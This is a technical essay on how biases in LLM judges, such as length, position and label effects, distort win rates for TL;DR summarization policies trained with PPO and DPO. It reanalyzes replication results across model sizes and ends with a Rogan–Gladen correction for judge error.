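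The three-policy example shows how large the overcorrection can be. Suppose people have a length coefficient of 1 and the judge has one of 2, so the excess is still 1. The large policy writes summaries 1.4 times as long as the references, and its win rate is 60% with human raters and 68% with the judge. Full length control divides the human odds of 1.5 by 1.4 and gives 52%, which is as far below the human figure as the judge's raw win rate is above it. Recovering the 60% means removing only the excess, which requires human judgments to estimate $\gamma_H$.

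Another option is to set the length beforehand. AdapAlpaca, as *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes it, matches the reference answer's length to that of the answer being tested. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) instead adds a length limit to the instruction, because for many requests nobody has defined how long a good answer should be. It also found that length-controlled AlpacaEval could still be manipulated, since changing the requested length moved one model's score between 23% and 29%.

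The TL;DR task already has a length limit, which a replicator can enforce. They can then compare policies whose summaries have similar lengths, as Park and colleagues did by varying $\beta$ and $\alpha$. The length effect then largely cancels between the policies, however much weight the judge gives to length. This can show which training method makes better use of a given number of words, but not whether people would have preferred a longer summary.

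## What does position bias do when the order is randomized?

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose a summary because of the slot it appears in. It should be easier to handle than length bias, because the slot has nothing to do with quality, while longer summaries usually contain more. Rafailov and colleagues chose the order at random for every comparison, and Huang and colleagues did so "to remove positional bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo". Random order stops the bias from favoring either policy overall, but the verdicts that depended on the slot stay in the average, and each is equally likely to favor either policy.

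### Showing each pair twice

To measure position bias, researchers show the judge each pair in both orders. A judge that picks the same summary both times is following the summary, and one that picks the same slot both times is following the slot. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, called the share of pairs with different results in the two orders the conflict rate. They had GPT-4 and ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) compare answers to 80 questions from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with answers from ChatGPT and from another open chatbot, Alpaca-13B:

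| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when shown first | Vicuna's win rate when shown second | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90% | 52.5% |

The prompt had told both judges not to let the order affect them.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made the test harder by having GPT-3.5 write both answers to each question, so the two were very similar. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 did so for 46.2%. When the verdicts changed, both judges mostly favored the first answer. ChatGPT had favored the second in the Vicuna study, and GPT-4 favored the second when it judged debates in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language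 Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024). The direction of the bias evidently depends on the task and prompt as well as the model.

Some judges are also influenced by how the answers are labeled. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75% of Zheng and colleagues' pairs, but in only 11% after they renamed the two assistants. The scripts for the TL;DR task label whichever summary comes first "A", so randomizing the order also randomizes the labels.

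Lee and colleagues found position bias in PaLM 2 on TL;DR pairs, especially in its smaller versions. They suggested that this bias could partly explain why these versions agreed less often with OpenAI's labelers.

### Newer judges

Position bias has become much weaker in the best models, but not in all of them. Mikhailov and colleagues showed twelve judges each pair in both orders and let them call ties. These are the results for six of the judges, averaged over seven languages and five criteria:

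| Judge | Chose the first slot both times | Chose the second slot both times | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the judge moved between a tie and a preference. Qwen3-32B has almost no overall preference for either slot, yet nearly a third of its verdicts changed with the order. Checking only whether a judge chooses "A" about half the time would miss this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar case. GPT-4.1-mini chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 17 of 29 questions, which is consistent with no overall bias, but 24 of the questions individually showed a significant position effect.

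Small models still show strong position bias. On 1,120 answer pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the order of the answers changed 25.3% of verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% from Qwen3-4B and 76.2% from Llama 3 8B.

*Judging the Judges* reached a more optimistic conclusion, calling position bias negligible in all five judges it tested. The bias was at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first response, but the two responses in each test pair were identical and the judges could call a tie. Two summaries of the same Reddit post are similar but not identical. Zheng and colleagues' judges in 2023 also always called a tie on identical answers, yet they chose by position when the answers were only similar.

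The figures from Mikhailov and colleagues are probably also lower because they allowed ties, whereas the main TL;DR prompts force a choice between A and B. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) forced a choice between pieces of code. It reported each judge's accuracy at predicting developers' preferences, both on all pairs and on only those where the judge chose consistently. Some judges scored far below 50% on all pairs, so a changed verdict presumably counted as a mistake. If so, dividing the accuracy on all pairs by the accuracy on consistent pairs gives the share of consistent verdicts. For GPT-5 that share was 76% to 86%, depending on the type of coding task, so the other 14% to 24% changed with the order or were unusable.

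### What random order fixes

Suppose a fraction $b$ of the judge's verdicts depends only on the order of the summaries, and the policy wins a share $w$ of the rest. If $b$ is 0.3, $w$ is 60%, and the order-dependent verdicts all go to the first summary, a policy that always appears first gets a win rate of $0.7 \times 60\% + 30\% = 72\%$. A policy that always appears second gets $0.7 \times 60\% = 42\%$.

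With a random order, each policy gets half of the slot-dependent verdicts on average, and the expected win rate is

$$(1-b)\,w + \frac{b}{2}$$

In the example this is 57%. The formula is the same whether the judge prefers the first slot, the second, or a mixture. Neither policy gains an advantage, but every result moves toward 50%:

| Win rate among the other verdicts ($w$) | Reported if $b$ is 0.3 throughout | Reported if $b$ is 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.2 |
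|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 56% |
| 70% | 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 71% | 74% |

A 20-point rise looks like 14 points if $b$ is constant, although the policies keep their order. If $b$ falls, the rise looks like 18 points.

A falling $b$ is the more realistic case when the better policies beat their opponent by a wider margin. GPT-4's conflict rate was 46.3% when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT and 5.0% when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the lower rate to a larger difference in quality. They also found that GPT-4's verdicts often changed with the order when its scores for the two answers differed by 1 point or less on a 10-point scale, and were fairly stable when the scores differed by 3 or more.

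A change in $b$ alone can raise the reported win rate. If $w$ stays at 70% while $b$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the rate rises from 62% to 66%.

The compression can be severe with a weak judge. When ChatGPT compared Vicuna's answers with its own, Vicuna won 2.5% of the time in one order and 82.5% in the other, so random order would have given it a win rate of about 42.5%. ChatGPT's result was the same in both orders on only 14 of the 80 questions, and Vicuna won at most two of those, even though the average makes the contest look fairly close.

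### How much of the compression is an error?

Solving the formula for $w$ and reporting that instead could be misleading, because $w$ describes only the pairs on which the judge had a stable preference, and people may be closer to evenly split on the rest.

Suppose the judge's win rate matches people's on the stable pairs, and people prefer the policy at rate $h_s$ on the slot-dependent ones. The reported win rate then falls short of the human one by

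$$b\left(h_s - \tfrac12\right)$$

If people are evenly split on the slot-dependent pairs, random order introduces no error. If those pairs are 30% of the total ($b = 0.3$), with a human win rate of 60% on them ($h_s$) and a win rate of 80% on the rest ($w$), the human win rate over all pairs is 74%. The judge's win rate in random order is 71%, which is 3 points too low. Leaving out the slot-dependent pairs gives $w$, which is 6 points too high.

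In the volunteer study by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 judged each pair in one randomly chosen order. Under the concise prompt, GPT-4's win rate for DPO was 54%, compared with the volunteers' 58%. If position bias alone caused the gap, and people liked DPO equally well on all the pairs, GPT-4 would have had to choose by position on half of them. That is possible, since it's close to GPT-4's conflict rate for Vicuna and ChatGPT, but sampling error could also account for 4 points.

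When the order is randomized, choices based on position act like coin flips, which pull a result toward 50% but not past it. Position bias therefore doesn't explain the other discrepancies well, namely why GPT-4 favored PPO over DPO under the simple prompt and why it exaggerated PPO's lead over the SFT model. In the SFT matchup, position bias would have made GPT-4's preference for PPO look weaker. If GPT-4 chose by position on 20% of those pairs, for instance, it chose the SFT summary on only 27.5% of the others, compared with 32% overall under the concise prompt.

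### Random order or both orders?

Zheng and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues, and *West-of-N* judged each pair in both orders instead of randomizing the order, and counted a tie unless the same answer won both times.

Judging each pair in both orders takes two judge calls, and it doesn't undo the compression if a tie counts as half a win, because inconsistent pairs still contribute $b/2$ to the average, as they do under random order. It does improve precision. If $j$ is the reported win rate, each pair adds a variance of $j(1-j)$ under random order. Judging both orders reduces this by $b/4$, because an inconsistent pair always counts as one half instead of randomly as 0 or 1.

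Here is what each method would give in a close matchup like DPO against PPO, with $w$ at 58% and $b$ at 0.4:

| Method | Pairs | Judge calls | Expected win rate | Standard error | Lead over 50%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 150 | 150 | 54.8% | 4.1 points | 1.2 |
| Both orders, ties count as half | 150 | 300 | 54.8% | 3.1 points | 1.5 |
| Both orders, ties dropped | 150 | 300 | 58.0% | 5.2 points | 1.5 |
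| Random order | 300 | 300 | 54.8% | 2.9 points | 1.7 |

Dropping the ties raises DPO's win rate but does not strengthen the evidence that DPO is better, because only 90 pairs remain. A paper that reported only DPO's outright wins would give 35%, which looks like a loss without PPO's 25% and the 40% of ties.

For the same number of calls, judging new pairs in random order gives more evidence here than judging each pair in both orders. When the win rate is near 50%, using both orders is better only if $b$, the share of pairs on which the judge follows the slot, exceeds one half. The TL;DR test set has about 6,550 posts, so a replicator who wants a more precise win rate can usually just judge more of them. Using both orders makes more sense when pairs are scarce, as they are when people must judge them too. It also shows how often the judge follows the slot, which single-order verdicts can't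 show, however many there are. Because Rafailov and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used single orders, we can't calculate $b$ for their main results.

The evidence that swapping the order improves agreement with people is modest. Wang, Li and colleagues compared six judgments in one order with three in each order. Using both orders raised agreement with the human majority from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT, a gain of only one to three questions out of 80. In *Judging the Judges*, swapping by itself significantly improved agreement only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 4.7 points, and this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The human labels in that study included ties, so some of the gain may have come from matching them.

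### Using the judge's probabilities

A judge can choose the first summary in both orders and still favor one of the two overall. Suppose it gives a summary a 90% chance of being better when that summary comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. Its written answer is "A", the first summary, both times, which counts as a tie. But the average probability is 65%, which favors that summary. Lee and colleagues averaged PaLM 2's probabilities in this way.

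Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested how much information written verdicts lose. They had Llama 3.1 8B judge pairs from RewardBench, a set of responses with known human preferences, and gave half credit for a tie. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took a verdict from each order and combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from both orders before taking a verdict. Random guesses on the inconsistent pairs would have earned the same half credit on average, so the 16-point gain means that the model had real preferences on many pairs where its written verdicts canceled out.

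Llama wrote its reasoning before each verdict in this test, as Rafailov and colleagues' prompts also require, so averaging the probabilities can help even when the judge reasons first. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning pushed the probabilities toward 0 or 1 and made severe position bias more common. Wang, Li and colleagues, though, found that writing an explanation before the scores raised agreement with people, from 52.7% to 56.5% for GPT-4. Writing a sentence of comparison before the verdict might therefore make GPT-4 a better judge of most summaries but make its preference between close ones harder to recover.

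## Does the replicated scaling result survive the judge's errors?

Huang and colleagues concluded that they had reproduced the scaling behavior of OpenAI's 2020 experiments. As their models grew, the SFT models' ROUGE scores rose, the reward models predicted labelers' choices more accurately, and the PPO policies won more often against the reference summaries. GPT-3.5 judged the policies' summaries against the references, in place of the human raters OpenAI had used.

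### Twelve PPO runs

The models came from Pythia, a family of open models designed for comparing sizes. Huang and colleagues trained the 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B versions with four random seeds each. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI tuned it separately for each stage. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B policy's summaries over the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time.

The paper plots the other win rates but doesn't list them. The project's code repository, *summarize_from_feedback_details*, has scripts for redrawing the plots but no table of results. A later paper on a rival training method, *REBEL* (2024), gives a win rate of 77.6% for the 6.9B PPO policy and credits the figure to Huang and colleagues.

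Two of the four 1B runs failed. Their KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in PPO's penalty, reached about 50 and 85. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.25 reward points, compared with about 0.9 for OpenAI's final 1.3B policy. Both runs still earned a higher total reward than the successful ones, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. Some of the output ran words together without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

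These failures could make the effect of size look much larger than it is. If the two successful 1B runs won 60% of their comparisons, the average for all four would be at most 40%. At least 20 points of the gap between 1B and 6.9B would then come from failed training.

Small models may also fail more often, which would be a real effect of size. But if failures were equally likely at every size, two failures among twelve runs would both be 1B runs about 9% of the time. The single learning rate might also have suited the larger models better.

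A later run shows that the 1B setup can work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and employs several of the replication's authors, used the 1B SFT and reward models to train a new PPO policy at the same learning rate. Its documentation page *PPO Trainer* reports that GPT-4o mini preferred this policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model's.

### One policy in common with 2020

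OpenAI's released 1.3B policy is the only direct link between GPT-3.5's judgments and the 2020 human evaluation, in which OpenAI's labelers gave it a 61% win rate. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, Huang and colleagues found that their 2.8B and 6.9B policies outperformed the released policy, but they did not claim this for their 1B policies. Their text does not include the released policy's win rate under GPT-3.5.

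The two evaluations don't match exactly:

- **Checkpoint:** The released policy is presumably the one that the labelers judged, since Stiennon and colleagues describe the release as their 1.3B models.
- **Temperature:** The labelers read summaries generated at temperature 0. Huang and colleagues list 0.7 for PPO training, which may or may not also apply to their evaluation.
- **Posts:** OpenAI evaluated on posts it had not used to select models, and Huang and colleagues used the validation split.
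- **Length:** The two length limits were about the same.

Even a perfect match would calibrate the judge at only one point. Recall that $s$ is how often the judge agrees when people prefer the policy, and $t$ is how often it agrees when people prefer the opponent. Suppose GPT-3.5 had given the 1.3B policy 65%. Many pairs of $s$ and $t$ would fit, and they disagree about everything else:

| $s$ | $t$ | Judge's win rate when people say 61% | Judge's win rate when people say 70% |
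|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.82 | 65% | 72% |
| 0.85 | 0.66 | 65% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 65% | 67% |

A 9-point improvement in human preference could appear as anything from 2 to 7 points in a model judge's verdicts. The 6.9B result would rule out the last judge, because that judge would choose a policy's summaries only 75% of the time even if people always preferred them.

OpenAI also released its 1.3B supervised baseline. Scoring it too would have given Huang and colleagues a second anchor and let them solve for both $s$ and $t$, assuming that the values were the same for both policies. That assumption isn't safe, because GPT-4's error rates in the volunteer study varied too much between policies. An anchor built on OpenAI's policies also might not apply to the Pythia policies, which started from different pretrained models.

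### Did larger reward models move toward people or toward GPT-3.5?

One part of the replication doesn't need a model judge at all. Huang and colleagues tested their reward models on choices that OpenAI's labelers had made, and also measured how often the reward models agreed with GPT-3.5:

| Reward model | Agreement with the 2020 labelers | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% |
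| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The Pythia reward models' accuracy on the human labels rose by about 2.2 points per doubling in size, close to the 1.8 points that OpenAI reported in 2020. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.4 points, and accuracy increased with every step in size in 13 of the 16 batches of labels. Accuracy also rose with size on comparisons of news summaries, which were not in the training data. This is good evidence that larger Pythia reward models predict human judgments better.

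The larger reward models also agreed more with GPT-3.5. Between 2.8B and 6.9B, agreement with the labelers rose by 2.0 points and agreement with GPT-3.5 by 4.1. Noise in the human labels could explain some of the difference. If each labeler picks the majority's choice 84% of the time, as in the simple model used earlier, a 2.0-point gain on individual labels corresponds to a gain of about 2.9 points on the majority's choices, which is still less than 4.1.

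The level of agreement between the reward model and GPT-3.5 is more revealing, because it is higher than their shared agreement with people would explain. Under the same statistical model, the 6.9B reward model would pick the majority's favorite about 78% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed with individual people on 63% of TL;DR pairs, which would mean picking the majority's favorite about 69% of the time. If the reward model and GPT-3.5 shared only what they have in common with people, they would agree on about 61% of pairs, but they agreed on 77%.

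The conclusion holds even if some pairs are harder than others. In the extreme case, where people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the reward model and GPT-3.5 would still have to agree on roughly 70–80% of the evenly split pairs. The 63% comes from a different prompt and sample, and it may be low because of ties. Even so, the two models probably share preferences that people don't have.

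PPO trains the policy to score highly under the reward model, so if larger reward models share more of these preferences with GPT-3.5, its judgments will exaggerate the benefit of size. The overlap is only partial, since GPT-3.5 rejected the run-together words that the 1B reward models had rewarded.

The 40% figure for the 1B model is hard to believe. If it were true, training against that reward model should have produced summaries that GPT-3.5 judged worse, lowering the 1B win rate and making the effect of size look steeper. But in the later Hugging Face run, training against a 1B reward model from the same replication nearly doubled the win rate under GPT-4o mini. Accidentally reversing the labels would turn 60% into 40%, and 60% would fit the other two sizes much better, but it is only a guess that this happened.

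### Do larger policies still rank higher with other judges?

Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer* is the best check with a second judge. In online DPO, the policy generates new pairs of summaries during training, the reward model picks the better one in each pair, and DPO trains the policy on that choice. Hugging Face started from the SFT and reward models of Huang and colleagues and reported win rates against the references from two judges, GPT-4o mini and an older GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613). The page presents these as results of one experiment but doesn't state that both judges scored summaries from the same checkpoints.

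*REBEL* trained its own Pythia policies, had GPT-4 compare 600 summaries with the references, and averaged the results over three seeds. Its method trains the policy so that changes in the relative probability of two summaries match the difference in their rewards.

| Policies | Judge | 1B (1.4B in *REBEL*) | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Hugging Face | GPT-4o mini | 33.0% | not reported | 41.5% |
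| SFT, Hugging Face | GPT-4 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 31.6% |
| SFT, *REBEL* | GPT-4 | 24.9% | 28.2% | 45.2% |
| DPO, Hugging Face | GPT-4 | 42.2% | 51.7% | 70.1% |
| DPO, *REBEL* | GPT-4 | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Online DPO, Hugging Face | GPT-4o mini | 62.6% | not reported | 74.2% |
| Online DPO, Hugging Face | GPT-4 | 54.2% | 74.6% | 79.6% |
| *REBEL*'s method | GPT-4 | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

The larger model does better in every row of the table. I left out *REBEL*'s PPO results because they come from two different judges. The 51.7% and 67.4% for the 1.4B and 2.8B policies are from GPT-4, but the 77.6% for the 6.9B policy comes from Huang and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5.

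Length bias can't easily explain the whole improvement. An online DPO policy's odds of winning under GPT-4 rose by a factor of 3.3 from 1B to 6.9B. Even if GPT-4's excess length coefficient were 1, the larger policy's summaries would have to be 3.3 times as long as the 1B policy's to explain this increase. Hugging Face capped summaries at 53 tokens, so the 1B policy's would have to average 16 tokens or fewer. The smaller gain under GPT-4o mini would require summaries about 1.7 times as long, which is unlikely but harder to rule out.

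If the order of the summaries is random, position bias can't reverse a ranking on its own either, because it only pulls win rates toward 50%. A bigger danger is that the judge's error rates change with the policy. If people liked the 1B and 6.9B online DPO policies equally, GPT-4 could produce its 25-point gap only if $s$ rose and $t$ fell by about 25 points each. Shifts that large occurred in the volunteer study, but between matchups of very different quality. The 12-point gap under GPT-4o mini would require shifts of only 12 points.

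The ranking of the 6.9B policies above the 1B ones is therefore fairly secure, especially since people preferred the larger of OpenAI's two policies in 2020. The ranking of 6.9B above 2.8B is less secure, since online DPO gained only 5 points between those sizes under GPT-4. Hugging Face lists one training run per size, and the failed runs in the original replication show how much results can depend on the seed.

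### When training goes too far

A comparison of model sizes also depends on how far each policy has been optimized. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B Pythia policies with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method and size, they tried seven values of $\beta$, the setting that controls how close the policy stays to the SFT model.

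As judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the policies' win rates against the dataset's summaries first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 1B policies drifted further at the same $\beta$ and began to decline almost immediately. The larger policies did much better, and the 6.9B policies trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Many of the less constrained runs peaked after a quarter of the training data.

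This supports the idea that the 1B PPO runs failed partly because of model size. It also shows that testing every size at a single $\beta$ doesn't hold the amount of optimization constant. In *REBEL*, DPO's KL divergence was 29.6 at 1.4B and 64.3 at 2.8B, so the larger policy had moved much further from its SFT model.

To describe the rise and fall, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the curve

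$$R(d) = d(\alpha - c \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $R$ the win rate, while $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. The form comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who used a gold reward model in place of people because human comparisons were expensive. They found that the constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model being optimized.

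The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/c - 1}$. If a judge does better than chance and its $s$ and $t$ stay the same, its errors will stretch or shift the curve without moving the peak. The point where training starts to do harm is therefore easier to trust than the win rate there. A judge that rewards length could still place the peak too late if policies write more as they drift, and these policies could write up to 512 tokens. But adding Park and colleagues' length term to DPO did not stop the 2.8B policy's decline, so excess length can't be the only cause.

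All of these evaluations used one judge and 256 posts, a sample size that gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points near 50%. They also sampled at temperature 1, which may put small models at a disadvantage, since weaker models assign more probability to poor word choices. A test at temperature 0 might therefore find a smaller gap between model sizes.

### How steep is the improvement?

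The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. To compare series that cover different sizes, we can divide each gain by the number of doublings between the smallest and largest model:

| Policies | Judge | Win rates | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's PPO, 1.3B to 6.7B | Labelers | 61% to about 70% | 3.8 points |
| Online DPO, 1B to 6.9B | GPT-4o mini | 62.6% to 74.2% | 4.2 points |
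| Online DPO, 1B to 6.9B | GPT-4 | 54.2% to 79.6% | 9.1 points |
| *REBEL*'s method, 1.4B to 6.9B | GPT-4 | 55.1% to 78.1% | 10.0 points |

Changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4 more than doubles the apparent benefit of size for what seem to be the same policies. Adding a fixed correction wouldn't reconcile the two judges, because GPT-4 scored the 1B policy about 8 points lower and the 6.9B policy 5 points higher.

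Position bias may explain part of the difference. In tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, GPT-4o mini chose the same slot in both orders on about 29% of pairs. If it did the same here, with the order randomized, the bias would shrink a 25-point gain to about 18 points. The gain measured with GPT-4o mini was 12 points, so something else must have contributed.

GPT-4 may also have exaggerated the gain from scaling. In the volunteer study, PPO's lead over the SFT model was more than twice as large when GPT-4 judged the summaries as when the volunteers did. If larger policies write more of whatever GPT-4 favored in the PPO summaries, its judgments could inflate a 6.9B policy's lead over a 1B policy in the same way.

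GPT-4o mini's slope is close to the slope from human raters in 2020, but this doesn't make it the better judge. OpenAI's policies started from different pretrained models and learned from different reward models, so people's preference for the Pythia policies could rise faster or slower with model size than it did for OpenAI's.

How the improvement varies with model size is also uncertain. With GPT-4 as the judge, online DPO gained 20 points from 1B to 2.8B and only 5 from 2.8B to 6.9B, while ordinary DPO gained 10 and then 18. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the methods really scale differently or whether the differences come from a few lucky and unlucky runs.

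Ordinary DPO shows that such results can be repeated with a similar judge. Hugging Face's and *REBEL*'s DPO results differ by at most 2 points at each model size, so the DPO slope is less likely to come from a lucky run. But any error the two GPT-4 judges share would appear in both papers.

### PPO against imitation

PPO's advantage over the SFT model is better supported than the effect of model size. In *REBEL*, PPO's win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 27 points higher than the SFT model's at 1.4B and 39 points higher at 2.8B. In Hugging Face's new 1B run, judged by GPT-4o mini, the difference was 32 points. Huang and colleagues found PPO ahead even among summaries of similar length, and human judgments from both the DPO study and the 2020 project also favored PPO.

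The claim applies only to successful runs, since the two failed 1B policies won less than 20% of comparisons against the reference summaries, well below typical results for SFT models. The size of the advantage is also unreliable, because a judge can make the same mistakes as the reward model used to train the policy.

*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) gives an idea of how much a shared judge can matter. Its method, XRLHF, uses a reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, to find unsatisfactory summaries and then trains the policy to improve on them. The same DeBERTa model and GPT-4 then judged the policies against the SFT model:

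| Policy before XRLHF | XRLHF's gain, judged by DeBERTa | XRLHF's gain, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, PPO | 11.0 points | 8.8 points |
| Pythia 2.8B, ReMax | 12.9 points | 9.2 points |
| Llama 2 7B, PPO | 11.6 points | 4.1 points |
| Llama 2 7B, ReMax | 7.8 points | 10.2 points |

Three of the four gains are larger when the judge is the model that helped with training. Both judges still showed an improvement in every case, which a comparison using DeBERTa alone could not have established. But they gave opposite rankings of PPO and ReMax, another reinforcement learning method, before XRLHF, and their rankings reversed between the two base models.

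### Beating the references

Whether a policy beats the Reddit authors depends on its absolute win rate, so a judge's errors matter more here than for a ranking. Small policies have win rates close enough to 50% that these errors could change the answer. In *REBEL*, GPT-4 gave a 1.4B PPO policy a win rate of 51.7%, and the three judges Ono and colleagues tried disagreed about whether a 1B policy beat the Reddit authors' summaries.

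At 6.9B the result is more robust. If people were evenly split between a policy and the references, a judge could give the policy a 78% win rate only by favoring it in most of the comparisons where people preferred the reference. For example, with $s$ at 0.85, $t$ would have to be 0.29. That would be an extreme bias, but the volunteers' ratings can't rule it out because they never judged the references.

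Such a bias could come from self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own writing. None of the Pythia summaries came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so self-preference in this narrow sense doesn't apply. But a judge might also favor text that is predictable to it, whoever wrote it, and the reference summaries were written by people, often in fragments.

Huang and colleagues give an example from a 22-year-old who has feelings for a friend. The reference summary begins "long relationship; fell in love with an other person; admitted it". The summary from a 1B DPO policy begins "I recently started to have feelings for another person." Their 6.9B reward model scored the DPO summary 3 points higher, equivalent to predicting that 95% of labelers would choose it. People might well agree, since the DPO summary is easier to follow and mentions the girlfriend. But a judge that rewarded only complete,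 conventional sentences would also choose it.

Such a preference would help every policy against the reference summaries. If larger policies write more conventional text, it could help them more and inflate the apparent effect of size. It would partly cancel in a direct comparison between two policies. Nobody seems to have measured this preference for TL;DR summaries. A preference for text from another OpenAI model would have favored OpenAI's released checkpoint, which makes the larger Pythia policies' wins over that checkpoint slightly more convincing.

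The exact win rates are the weakest part of the result. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* and *REBEL* both used GPT-4 to judge a 2.8B Pythia SFT model, but its win rates in the two papers differ by 20 points, as much as the gain from 1.4B to 6.9B among *REBEL*'s SFT models. PPO's lead over the SFT model was 9 points in the first paper and 39 in the second, and the two papers ranked PPO and DPO differently. Hugging Face and Ono et al. reported SFT win rates much closer to *REBEL*'s, so the first paper's prompt, sampling or opponent probably differed in some important way.

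### What the newer studies add

Most papers from 2025 and 2026 that use this task test a new training method, often at one model size. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, for instance, trained only a 2.8B Pythia policy. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) used 2.8B and 6.9B Pythia models and had GPT-4 compare 600 summaries with the references. Each of its new methods beat its baseline at both sizes, which suggests that the gains aren't specific to one size. But results from two sizes and one judge add little to the evidence on scaling.

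*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) introduced a way to generate more varied samples during training. With this method, Pythia 1B won 60.0% to 62.1% of its comparisons, depending on the reinforcement learning algorithm, and Qwen 2.5 7B won about 11 percentage points more. But Qwen is a newer model family with different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

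The choice of baseline can also hide an effect of model size. In the XRLHF study, PPO's win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 70.4% with Pythia 2.8B and 68.4% with Llama 2 7B. Each policy was compared with its own SFT model, so the Llama policy may have written much better summaries than the Pythia policy and still won less often because its baseline was stronger.

People did rate summaries for *HAEPO* (2025), which compared another new training method with DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The new method's summaries averaged 4.4 with a 1B Llama model and 4.3 with a 1.5B Qwen model. These two models are too close in size, and too different in other ways, to test scaling. The raters also scored the summaries instead of comparing them with the references.

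## How can a replicator check and correct a model judge?

The replications so far have thousands of judgments from models and very few from people. A replicator who can afford a few hundred human judgments should first settle on a judge, screen it on the 2020 comparisons, and then have people judge a random sample of the new summaries. These new human judgments cost the most, but the 2020 data can't replace them.

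### Fix the judge before looking at win rates

Before computing any win rates, the replicator should write down the judge model's dated version, the full prompt, the temperature, and the rules for ordering summaries and handling ties and unreadable answers. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's win rate against PPO was 47% with one prompt and 54% with another, so changing the prompt afterwards can change which method wins.

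The comparisons OpenAI released in 2020 are a good place to choose the prompt, because that leaves the fresh human judgments free to measure the judge's error. With 1,000 of them, an agreement rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The labelers' confidence ratings let the replicator check hard pairs separately from easy ones. Many comparisons also include a reference summary. Since the data cover many pairs of policies, the replicator can calculate the judge's two accuracy rates for each pair and see how much they vary. (As before, $s$ is how often the judge agrees when people prefer the policy, and $t$ is how often it agrees when people prefer the opponent.)

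A good score on this test is a minimum requirement, because the summaries came from older and mostly weaker policies. Most pairs also have just one label, so we can't tell a judge's mistake from a labeler's unusual choice.

Newer judges may also have been trained on the public labels, a concern that *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* raises about SummEval and MT-Bench. As a rough check, when labelers agree with each other 73% of the time, even a perfect judge would match at most 84% of single labels, so a judge that scores well above 84% has probably memorized some of the labels.

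### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If we know $s$ and $t$, we can work backward from the judge's win rate $j$ to the human win rate $h$. Solving the earlier equation, $j = sh + (1-t)(1-h)$, for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{j + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For DPO under the concise prompt (C), $s$ was 0.68, $t$ was 0.65 and $j$ was 54%. The formula must return the volunteers' 58% here because $s$ and $t$ came from the same judgments.

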